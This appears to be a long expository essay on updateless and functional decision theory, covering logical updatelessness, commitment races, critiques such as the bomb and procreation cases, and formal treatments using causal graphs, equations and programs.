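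An agent using the same method pays in counterfactual mugging with a hard-to-calculate digit and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. But Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it determines *f*. A slower-growing *f* lets the agent commit before it can calculate easier facts, but leaves it with poor beliefs for longer. In the follow-up, Demski notes that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. Those beliefs would have to be at least good enough for the agent to recognize how bad they are.

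For some problems, an agent may never be able to choose early enough. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting leaves the agent worse off, but never existing would be worse still. To choose planting for this reason, the agent must choose before it knows that it exists. If its first beliefs include axioms about itself or data from its senses, it is already too late to choose on that basis.

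Demski also thinks the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever *f* is. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 to the agent and staying put is worth 5. But if the agent crosses as a random experiment, which it sometimes makes to learn, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing brings 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would bring 0, as proved. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. So the agent concludes that crossing brings 0, and it stays put. A smaller *f* only delays this. Demski only sketches the argument, though, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubts it in the comments.

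### What to learn before committing

If the agent thinks too little before committing, it is bound to a bad policy, but if it thinks too much, it learns the prediction before it has committed. Soto thinks no general rule can avoid both dangers. The agent can't escape them by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, it has lost the benefit of committing, and if the decision doesn't, the agent has committed without using the information.

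Adding a stage doesn't help much. Richard Ngo suggests in the comments on Demski's 2017 post that the agent's earliest beliefs could determine how it uses its somewhat later beliefs to choose a policy. Soto replies that this protects the agent more from learning too much, but also means that a very early self makes more foolish decisions. The extra stage also doesn't settle how fast *f* should grow.

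Some facts are safe to learn. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which a predictor pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time.

| Policy | Second bit is 1 | Second bit is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the second bit is 1 | $1.25 | $0 | $0.625 |

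Looking is worth 12.5 cents on average if the predictor keeps the second bit fixed when it imagines the first one coming out differently. If it changes both, the agent should choose its policy before looking. So an agent should learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical case before it chooses. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, that would include how the predictor works but not what it forecasts. But an agent that understands how the predictor works well enough, and can work out the consequences, can deduce the forecast.

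The same post gives a reason to doubt that logical updatelessness is well defined. To work out what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, a predictor has to change the results of some of the agent's calculations and leave others alone. Two agents could then receive different rewards only because one calculates the digit in a way that the predictor fails to alter. This objection is weaker against Drescher's problem, where the predictor only has to forecast what the agent will actually do.

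One of Soto's commenters proposes that the agent use everything it can calculate but stay updateless about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it takes both boxes from a predictor it can simulate and gets only $1,000. The commenter considers losses of this kind worth accepting and suggests that the agent could sometimes avoid them by committing itself or building another agent. Soto answers that it would have to do so before it had thought much, so the commitment might be a bad one.

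In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents fear information. He argues that they can learn whatever they like, because they respond to each fact as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees but thinks the problem remains, because the earlier self must still decide which later acts may depend on which facts, and different priors give different answers.

### Commitment races

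The disagreement matters most when several agents each try to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who works out that the other will not swerve has a good reason to swerve herself, so each may prefer to commit to driving straight before thinking about the other. If both drivers do this, they crash. Demski says that two UDT agents in this position are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

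Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken to test open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent revises its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy and moves first. A normal driver swerves if he expects her to drive straight whatever he does, while a crazy one never swerves. Alice's prior probability that he is crazy is *p*.

| If he drives straight, Alice | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Average |
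|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should swerve if the probability *p* that the other driver is crazy is above 0.1. Suppose she has never thought of crazy drivers and plans to drive straight. Then she sees the other driver heading straight for her, and the possibility occurs to her. If she is open-minded and decides that her prior should have given it more than 10%, she swerves. A normal driver can foresee this and drive straight to make her think of the possibility, and she then loses 1 by swerving. A closed-minded Alice would be safe from this trick but would crash into anyone who really was crazy.

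Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and immune to such exploitation. They prefer the first property, which seems reasonable in this example because Alice loses 1 to the trick but would lose 10 in a crash. But they set aside logical uncertainty, so they do not say what an agent should do when the new thought is a theorem it has just proved, such as one stating the predictor's forecast.

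By 2023 Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, was unsure whether it was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists problems that UDT leaves open, including how to make logical updatelessness work and how to deal with commitment races among agents that reason about each other. In another problem, a population of mostly UDT agents includes a few CDT agents, and agents meet at random for a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's theory. With the payoffs of the twin case and 1% CDT agents, UDT agents who cooperate average $990,000 and CDT agents average $991,000. The CDT agents profit from their partners' cooperation and would have no obvious reason to change theories.

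Researchers have more recently studied when an agent would keep its decision theory instead of replacing it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents following several versions of UDT preserve their properties over time. Earlier studies of agents that must prove their actions safe ran into obstacles from Löb's theorem, so this approach uses expected utility instead. Such stability would help an agent keep to a policy it chose early, even if it had not thought long enough to choose a good one.

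## Procreation, the bomb and other cases against functional decision theory

An agent who follows FDT sometimes accepts a loss she can see and could easily avoid, because agents with her policy do well on average. Leaving $1,000 in a transparent box is a mild example. Critics of FDT have designed cases where the loss is far larger, or where it is hard to see how the policy helps anyone.

### Procreation

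Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, imagines a woman deciding whether to have a child. She knows that a child would make her miserable, but she would much rather be miserable than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised him against having a child, she would probably not exist.

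Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 60, and no life 0. Let *r* be her probability that her father faced the same choice and used FDT to make it. If she supposes that FDT recommends having a child, she exists and is miserable, which is worth 60. If she supposes that it recommends staying childless, then with probability *r* she never existed. Otherwise her father decided in some other way, and she is alive and happy. Staying childless is therefore worth (1 − *r*) × 100, so FDT recommends having the child if *r* is above 0.4. CDT and EDT agents already know that they exist, so they compare 100 with 60 and stay childless.

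Schwarz finds this stranger than FDT's advice about blackmail or transparent boxes. He grants that an engineer might want to build an agent who refuses blackmail, because her disposition affects how other people treat her. But nobody in this case has predicted or responded to the daughter's choice. Her father followed FDT whatever theory she follows, so an engineer who wanted her to have a good life would not give her FDT.

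One of Schwarz's readers, James, objects that the father cannot have faced the same choice. The daughter's reason for having a child is that her own existence depends on FDT's advice, and the story gives her father no such reason. If he had none, FDT would have told him to stay childless. Since he had a child, he can't have been following FDT, so *r* is zero and FDT tells the daughter to stay childless too. For *r* to be high, he must have had the same evidence about his own father, and so on back through the family. Another reader argues that the line could then never have started, because its first member had no FDT-following father and so no reason to have a child.

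Schwarz answers that the daughter only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. This makes the case coherent, since the first ancestor could have had the same evidence and been misled by it. But the case then needs a line of ancestors with matching evidence, which makes it much more contrived than it first appears.

A third reader complains that the payoffs change with the agent's theory, because staying childless gives a CDT agent a good life and an FDT agent no life. Defenders prefer a version in which the father followed whatever theory his daughter follows. With *r* at 0.9, only one in ten possible daughters in CDT families then exists, because CDT recommends staying childless. Possible daughters therefore average 10 in CDT families and 60 in FDT families. In Schwarz's version, the CDT daughter gets 100 and the FDT daughter 60. Schwarz's comparison seems more relevant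 to a daughter deciding what to do, since she can't choose her father's theory. But low payoffs alone don't refute FDT. Even *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post by one of FDT's critics, insists that being rational won't always benefit an agent in a world rigged against rational people.

### Refusing to pay a dollar

In Schwarz's blackmail case, the agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and she can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1. She will never be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. FDT tells her to refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz says of course she should pay, and he objects that FDT's reason is irrelevant because she is already being blackmailed.

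James replies that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay, and he wrongly targets a refuser with probability *e*. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs *e* × $100,000 on average, so FDT recommends refusing only if *e* is below one in 100,000. Schwarz accepts this but points out that he can stipulate a blackmailer as reliable as he likes. Even then, the policy of refusing saves less than $1 on average, while an agent who has received the demand loses $99,999 more by refusing than by paying.

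The objection also works without blackmail. In a story that Schwarz developed from a reader's suggestion, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she had worked out on Monday that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and that she gave him $20 instead of $10 because this amused her. An FDT agent in Fred's position compares ending up with $11 and ending up with $10, and returns the $9, even though he already has the full $20 and could keep it.

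Schwarz thinks a better way to design agents who resist blackmail is to change what they want. A CDT agent who is too proud to give in will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with the twin. This could explain why evolution might favour such behaviour without favouring FDT. Schwarz's proposal does not help an agent who has only the selfish preferences that the problems specify, and James objects that it blurs the difference between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them.

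### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill presented a case with even higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if the prediction was "right". The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, she explained that she had predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

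CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and take the right box. An FDT agent supposes that her procedure returns "left" when she sees the bomb and the note. The simulation would then almost certainly have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb. If she values her life at $1,000,000, this policy's expected cost is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. She therefore takes the left box and burns to death. At the same value of life, FDT recommends the left box whenever the error rate is below about one in 10,000, so the result doesn't require the predictor's extraordinary accuracy.

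MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He anticipates the reply that nobody is ever completely certain, and says a similar principle would cover near certainty.

The case needs some repair before it tests FDT. If the predictor simulated the agent looking at an empty left box, the simulated agent would naturally have taken it. A bomb would then result from an error unrelated to how she responds to bombs, and even UDT would recommend paying the $100, as a commenter on MacAskill's essay points out. The predictor must therefore have simulated her seeing the bomb. The note is also a problem, because an agent could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of whatever it predicts, and no predictor who always left a truthful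 note could then be accurate. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending FDT, avoids both problems by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she found a bomb and what she would do if she found none. The predictor places the bomb if she would take the right box in either case.

Another commenter suspects that the horror of the bomb distorts people's judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The case is then less gruesome, but the agent can still see which box holds the fine, and she is still choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000. The bomb or the fine is certain by the time she chooses, so a bias about tiny probabilities can't explain the judgement that she should pay the $100.

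### How rarely it happens

The most common defence of taking the left box is that people who would take it hardly ever see a bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), by the forum writer Heighn, endorses a comparison with air travel: passengers who boarded a plane that then crashed were not foolish, because their choice was reasonable given what they knew. Demski similarly compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a theory by how well its followers do over that whole process.

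These comparisons support the policy much better than the act. The passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded, and the gambler has nothing left to decide. But the agent knows about the bomb and can still pay $100 to avoid it. She is more like a passenger who learns before take-off that her plane will crash and can still get off.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the agent's prior. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but finds, after tasting both, that she prefers hummus should order hummus. Demski replies that a policy can prescribe different sandwiches for different discoveries, so the best policy by her prior is to order whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example. The bomb case is different because the predictor responds to the policy, so the policy that looks best beforehand requires the agent to ignore what she has discovered.

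*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that the agent doesn't know she will burn. The predictor's simulation sees the same bomb and note, so the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking the left box harms nobody and saves the real agent $100.

This argument helps only an agent who already expects to take the left box. Suppose she reasons causally and cares about what happens to the real agent. If she expects to take the right box, both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, so there is a 50% chance that she is real. Taking the left box then costs $500,000 on average, and taking the right box costs $100. If she is confident that she would take the left box, a real agent like her almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and the left box looks safe. The argument also fails if the predictor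 studied her brain without creating anything conscious, yet FDT still recommends the left box in that case.

### Whether the hitchhiker must die too

Defenders also reply that, under Guaranteed Payoffs, Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay the driver, because once she is in the city she knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Several commenters on MacAskill's essay point out that anyone who thinks she should pay must reject the principle. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) regards the hitchhiker as the more realistic test, because people constantly reveal how they will behave and others decide whether to trust them.

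This is a good argument against the principle, but it doesn't show that the agent should take the left box, because the two cases differ in an important way.

| Case | FDT recommends | Cost to the agent | Why an FDT agent is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, both full | Leaving the $1,000 | $1,000 | Predictor foresaw that she would leave it |
| Hitchhiker in the city | Paying the driver | $1,000 | Driver saw that she would pay |
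| Schwarz's blackmail | Refusing to pay $1 | Ruin | Blackmailer misjudged her |
| Bomb | Taking the left box | Death | Predictor misjudged her |

Gauthier's test distinguishes the hitchhiker, who is alive because of her policy, from the agent facing the bomb, who is in danger despite hers. Under this test, an agent should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The hitchhiker passes by paying, but the agent who takes the left box would have been better off without any commitment. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* notes that Gauthier can therefore take one transparent box and still pay $100 to avoid the bomb. The disadvantage is that an agent who holds his position sees a bomb nearly every time and keeps paying.

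A newer case removes this way out. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes the agent only if he expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, though this will benefit nobody. If she values waking life at $1,000,000 and her leg at $300,000, a policy of cutting it off has an expected value of $699,300, and a policy of refusing has one of $1,000. FDT recommends cutting it off, and Gauthier's test does too, since she is better off than if she had never woken. The payoffs have the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but there is no driver to repay. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg probably thinks she owes the driver something, which is not a reason to accept FDT.

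### Whether rival theories do any better

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that CDT and EDT have to give up principles that are just as plausible as Guaranteed Payoffs. Its case against CDT comes from the philosopher Jack Spencer. An agent chooses one of three boxes. One contains $40, and the other two contain $100 between them. If the predictor expects her to take the $40, he puts $50 in each of the other two. Otherwise he puts the whole $100 in the one of those two that he expects her to leave. A CDT agent always thinks one of those two boxes is worth at least $50, so she takes it and almost always finds it empty.

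Now suppose she can choose between a room where she receives $10 and a room where she plays this game, with the prediction made after she enters. She foresees that she would leave the game with nothing, so she takes the $10. But she could have entered the other room and taken the $40. In the essay's version with different prizes, she burns to death when she could have had a cookie. This happens every time, whereas an FDT agent almost never encounters MacAskill's bomb.

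For EDT, the essay uses a variant of XOR blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she has termites, which would cost her $100,000. A predictor writes to everyone who has termites, would pay him $1,000, or both. If she gets the letter and refuses to pay, she must have termites. If she pays, the chance is still 50%. An EDT agent therefore expects to lose $100,000 if she refuses and $51,000 if she pays, so she pays, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

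CDT and EDT agents could avoid both losses by sticking to a plan. The essay replies that the same resolve would justify leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs. So a critic can't use that principle against FDT and then defend CDT by appealing to resolve. But the critic may still find CDT's failure easier to accept. The CDT agent gives up $40 because she correctly predicts that she will choose badly later, while the FDT agent gives up her life in a single choice whose results she can see.

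### A predictor who only reads a sign

MacAskill's other main objection concerns predictors who don't model the agent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor might fill the opaque box only for Scots. Or she might know that the agent's favourite colour is green and paint the transparent box green to tempt the agent. Such a predictor could easily do better than chance without running the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems. MacAskill thinks this undermines the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

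Heighn accepts that an FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, and sees nothing wrong with that. This seems right, because even under EDT, an agent who knows her own nationality should take both boxes, as in the case where the predictor looked only at eye colour.

Demski suggests that nationality might still be connected to the agent's reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If an agent who read it imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the other readers choosing differently too. The connection would be weak, and Demski doubts that a change in how 10% of Scots choose would alter the prediction.

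MacAskill then imagines a physical process S that causes people to take one box and also causes money to be in it. If S does this directly, it is like the smoking lesion, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. In a second version, a person examines S and puts the money in if S will make the agent a one-boxer. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because the person is making a prediction. He thinks it is arbitrary for the advice to change because the cause works through a person. One could also make S gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

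Heighn replies that an FDT agent takes both boxes in each version, because what matters is whether the prediction depends on her decision procedure, not whether a person makes it. This removes MacAskill's particular contrast, but FDT still has to distinguish the procedure from its causes. Someone who examines S is examining her procedure if S is the arrangement of neurons that carries out her reasoning, but this is much less clear if S is a gene that influenced those neurons many years ago.

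Several commenters answer that sudden changes in advice are normal, as when the price of one hotel rises slowly until a traveller switches to another. But the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches, whereas in MacAskill's sequence the value of one-boxing seems to jump. The jump would disappear if the forecast could depend on the agent's procedure to different degrees. If the forecast follows the procedure with probability *d*, and is otherwise unaffected by it, one-boxing gains *d* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so the advice changes at *d* = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. FDT's defenders would need a way to determine *d* to use this answer.

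The problem also affects their favourite example, the hitchhiker. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that FDT would tell her to pay an ordinary driver, since the driver reads her face and doesn't run her algorithm. The best reply is that he doesn't need to run it if she runs it and her face shows the result. But if he can see only how honest she generally looks, his judgement doesn't depend on her algorithm, and an FDT agent would keep her money.

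### No answer, or the wrong one

Bentham's Bulldog argues both that FDT gives no determinate advice and that its advice is terrible, but these complaints apply to different cases. The bomb case specifies a simulation of the agent, so FDT's advice is fairly clear once we settle what the simulation saw. With process S, it is hard to work out what FDT recommends at all. Procreation raises both complaints, because the father and daughter may not be using the same function on the same inputs.

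MacAskill illustrates functional decision theory's lack of determinate advice with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign only when the first does not. The two are running different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning in that country, but the same algorithm if it has the opposite meaning there. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

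Heighn answers that both calculators rely on the same addition function whatever anyone takes the sign to mean, and a commenter points out that each display can be translated into the other. This deals with the calculators, but if such translations are allowed, too many processes may count as the same function. MacAskill worries that some process in the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision procedure under a suitable translation. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changed with her choice of boxes.

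Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT turns into a kind of EDT if it uses probabilities to avoid the question. On this approach, the agent asks what she would expect other algorithms to do if she learned that hers returned a certain act. Suppose an algorithm checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Refraining from smoking would be evidence that the algorithm had found nothing, so the agent would refrain, which is the mistake FDT was meant to avoid.

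A reader of Schwarz's post shows how the gap could matter in engineering. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit follows the majority. A CDT autopilot expects the other two to outvote it, so it is nearly indifferent between commands. An FDT autopilot should do better, because it supposes that all three outputs change together. But the autopilots issue commands many times a second in nearly identical conditions. If an FDT autopilot must also suppose that its earlier commands were different, the imagined plane is no longer where the instruments show it, and the reader expects a crash. A defender can reply that each new instrument reading is a new input, so the earlier commands stay fixed. That would give sensible commands, but FDT has no general rule for which inputs count as the same.

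Demski concedes that this is a serious difficulty but argues that CDT has a similar one, since it also takes its map of causes as given. But people have well-developed methods for discovering causes, including experiments, and nothing comparable for discovering dependence between algorithms. Demski also argued that CDT must eventually reason about impossible mathematics because physics is mathematical, but later withdrew the argument.

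A definition of similarity between algorithms would not settle the dispute about the bomb. Demski points out that UDT's standard for the best policy is clear in simple one-player games. It requires no comparison of algorithms there, and it still recommends the left box. MacAskill instead proposes using CDT to judge acts and dispositions separately, so that it can be best to be someone who would take the left box, but still wrong to take it.

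## Writing the problems as causal graphs, programs and logical formulas

Critics of FDT complain that nobody has said when two processes run the same function. Newcomb's problem can be told as a story without settling this, but anyone who writes it as a graph, a program or a logical formula has to settle it, along with what the agent knows and what her choice can change.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, the variables are the agent's act, the forecast and the money she receives. The money depends on the other two, but it is less obvious how to connect the act to the forecast.

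The simplest graph that MacDermott and colleagues consider has an arrow from the act to the forecast. This arrow records only a correlation, since the forecast came first. That is enough for an EDT agent, but a CDT agent who used this graph would take one box, because setting the act would change everything downstream of it, including the forecast. She needs a graph in which every arrow stands for a cause, such as one with a node for the agent's disposition and arrows from that node to the act and to the forecast. When she sets the act in this graph, she deletes the arrow into it. The probability of the forecast doesn't change, so she takes both boxes.

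The FDT graph has almost the same shape, but the top node stands for the output of the agent's decision function, and she sets that node instead of the act. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains why such a node is needed with an example much like Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators, in which Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers build devices that multiply the same two numbers. Someone who knows exactly how both devices work can learn nothing more from their history, but if she hasn't worked out the product, one device's result is still evidence about the other's. A shared physical cause therefore can't explain why it is evidence, so Altair adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each device's output. The outputs keep separate nodes because one device might have a fault.

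MacDermott and colleagues generalize this by giving every variable a second node, its "mechanism", which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, and an arrow runs from it to the forecast's mechanism. All three theories can use the resulting graph.

| Theory | What the agent does with the graph | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
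| EDT | Conditions on her act and observations | Her act is evidence about her rule, and so about the forecast |
| CDT | Sets her act and conditions on her observations | Her act is no evidence about her rule or the forecast |
| FDT | Sets her decision rule and ignores her observations | Her act and the forecast both change |

The arrow from the rule to the forecast can represent physical causation. If the predictor examined the agent's brain, the rule helped to cause the forecast. A version of CDT that sets the rule and ignores observations therefore takes one box even in the ordinary problem.

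In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players run the same source code, so whoever draws the graph must also decide what setting the agent's rule changes. It could change what the code compiles to on her own machine, which does not affect her twin, or how the code compiles everywhere, which changes her twin as well. The updateless version of CDT makes the narrower change and defects, while FDT makes the wider one and cooperates. Either choice gives a consistent graph.

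The theories also need different data. An EDT agent could watch similar agents and record what they did and what they received. A CDT agent would need an experiment that assigned acts at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. An FDT agent would need to know what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find that out. They suggest using an updateless version of EDT instead, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. This is practical, but it abandons the distinction between a forecast and a gene that FDT's defenders wanted to draw.

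Drawing a graph can also expose a badly stated problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects one-boxing. The forecast then depends on the act, and the act depends on the forecast the agent sees, so the arrows form a loop, which these graphs don't allow. The loop disappears if the forecast depends on the agent's decision rule rather than on the act.

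### Equations for a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the problem as equations and adds an explicit measure of how well a theory performs. Each variable is a function of its causes and a random term that covers everything else. An agent is one set of values for the random terms, so their probability distribution describes a population of agents. Let A be 1 if an agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 or 0 for the corresponding forecasts. With the usual sums, her payoff is

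U = $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y).

Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow a theory *d*, perhaps through education. The theory's score is E(U(*d*)), the average payoff that would result.

Sjölander takes CDT to recommend the act with the best average effect across the population, and contrasts it with "personal decision theory", which recommends the act with the best effect for the agent herself. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% not smoking, and each person gets 1 from the choice that is better for her and 0 from the other. Everyone smokes under CDT, and the average is 0.7, whereas under personal decision theory each person makes the choice that is better for her, and the average is 1.

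Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, given two assumptions. Each theory's followers must have correct beliefs about the quantities they compare when applying it, and a theory may affect payoffs only through the acts it recommends. CDT also scores at least as well as EDT under these assumptions.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because for a follower of personal decision theory, having correct beliefs means knowing exactly what she would receive from each act, and nobody can do better than to pick the larger amount. As Sjölander suspects, many philosophers would also call this theory CDT, because they are thinking of the agent's own expectations, not population averages.

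Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory people follow. Let Δ be how much the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Switching to CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor goes by age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If the predictor reads eye movements or brain activity and stays 99% accurate whatever people are taught, Δ is 0.98, and people average $990,000 under EDT and $11,000 under CDT.

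Sjölander's EDT agents take one box against either predictor if acts and forecasts correlate strongly enough in the existing population. But these agents use population averages. An ordinary EDT agent who knew her own age, sex and education would take both boxes against a predictor who used only those facts, as in the eye-colour case.

The best theory on this measure may involve choosing at random. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing with a probability equal to the square of the agent's probability of taking both boxes. She then does best by taking both with a probability of 1 in 2,000, which earns her 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

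Sjölander is right that people who call one theory better than another should say what they are measuring. But this measure is based on the effects of adopting a theory before the forecast, as one-boxers recommend. Schwarz would compare people who face the same boxes with the same contents, and by that standard two-boxers always do better.

### Different formal versions of EDT

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent normally takes both boxes. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, conclude that she takes one. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, to describe random processes with constraints. Their code for the ordinary problem amounts to this:

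1. Draw an act, with equal chances of one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. Draw a forecast in the same way.
3. Discard the run unless the forecast matches the act.
4. Discard the run unless the act is the one under evaluation.
5. Average the payoffs of the remaining runs.

One-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Di Lavore and Román apply the same reasoning to transparent boxes, and the result is one-boxing as long as no step discards the runs in which the agent sees something else. Without such a step, the procedure averages over both full and empty boxes, which makes it an updateless version of EDT.

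The usual version needs another step, which keeps only the runs where box B is full. With a 99% accurate predictor, the remaining two-boxing runs pay $1,000 more than the one-boxing runs, so the agent takes both boxes. With a perfect predictor, no two-boxing runs remain, so the value of two-boxing is undefined. The two verdicts therefore come from different formulas, both called EDT.

Everitt and colleagues find that EDT has two versions when an agent acts several times. The agent can condition on her next act alone or on her whole plan, including what she would do later. CDT has only one version, because setting a later act gives the agent no evidence about what she will observe before it.

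In their example, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of kittens. Untreated carriers fall ill, which has a utility of −10. Seeing a doctor prevents the illness and has a utility of −4. Among agents who skip the doctor, 20% of carriers and all healthy agents meet a kitten. Petting it has a utility of 1, but carriers pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents only 20%, so petting is evidence of carrying the parasite. Everitt and colleagues compare an EDT agent who conditions only on her next act with one who conditions on her whole plan. Neither would pet the kitten. The first values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so she sees the doctor. The second values it at about −3.5, because planning not to pet a kitten is evidence that she is healthy, so she stays at home.

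This second figure arises only because carriers who meet no kitten still choose at random between "pet" and "don't pet", and the calculation discards those who choose "pet". If they made no choice, the same formula would give about −5.1 and the agent would see the doctor after all, because most carriers never meet a kitten and so do nothing that conflicts with a plan not to pet one. To get the intended result, the model has to treat an agent's readiness to pet a kitten as a fact about her even if no kitten appears. The decision-rule node in a mechanised graph represents this kind of fact. With readiness included, skipping the doctor is worth −2, because only 20% of the agents who wouldn't pet a kitten are carriers.

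An EDT agent who conditions on her whole plan still refuses to look inside the opaque box before choosing. She values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking, but foresees that she wouldn't carry out that plan. To benefit from choosing a policy, she would also have to stop updating on what she sees.

### The world as a program

Dai's original version of UDT described the world as a program that calls the agent as a subroutine. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes only a few lines:

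```
world():
    forecast = agent()
    if forecast is "one box":  B = 1,000,000
    otherwise:                 B = 0
    act = agent()
    if act is "one box":       return B
    otherwise:                 return B + 1,000
```

A CDT agent supposes a different result for the second call and holds the first call's result fixed. An FDT or UDT agent supposes a different result for both, because a function with no inputs and no randomness returns the same result every time. An EDT agent supposes that the program has run and the second call returned a certain act, and she infers from this what the first call returned.

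In Drescher's version with transparent boxes, the first call becomes agent("full"), and the second becomes agent("full") or agent("empty"), depending on B. Both calls are to the same function, but they can return different acts when their inputs differ.

A second copy of the agent is harder to identify when it has a different name. Suppose the predictor has rewritten the agent's program with new variable names and calls it copy(). An agent who looks only for the exact text of her own program would miss the copy and take both boxes. Comparing only the results would count too many programs as copies. If agent() returns "one box", so does a one-line program that always returns "one box", but a predictor who ran that program would fill the box whatever the agent did. A better test is whether the agent can prove that the two programs return the same act without first working out which act it is.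 This test can't settle every case, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output.

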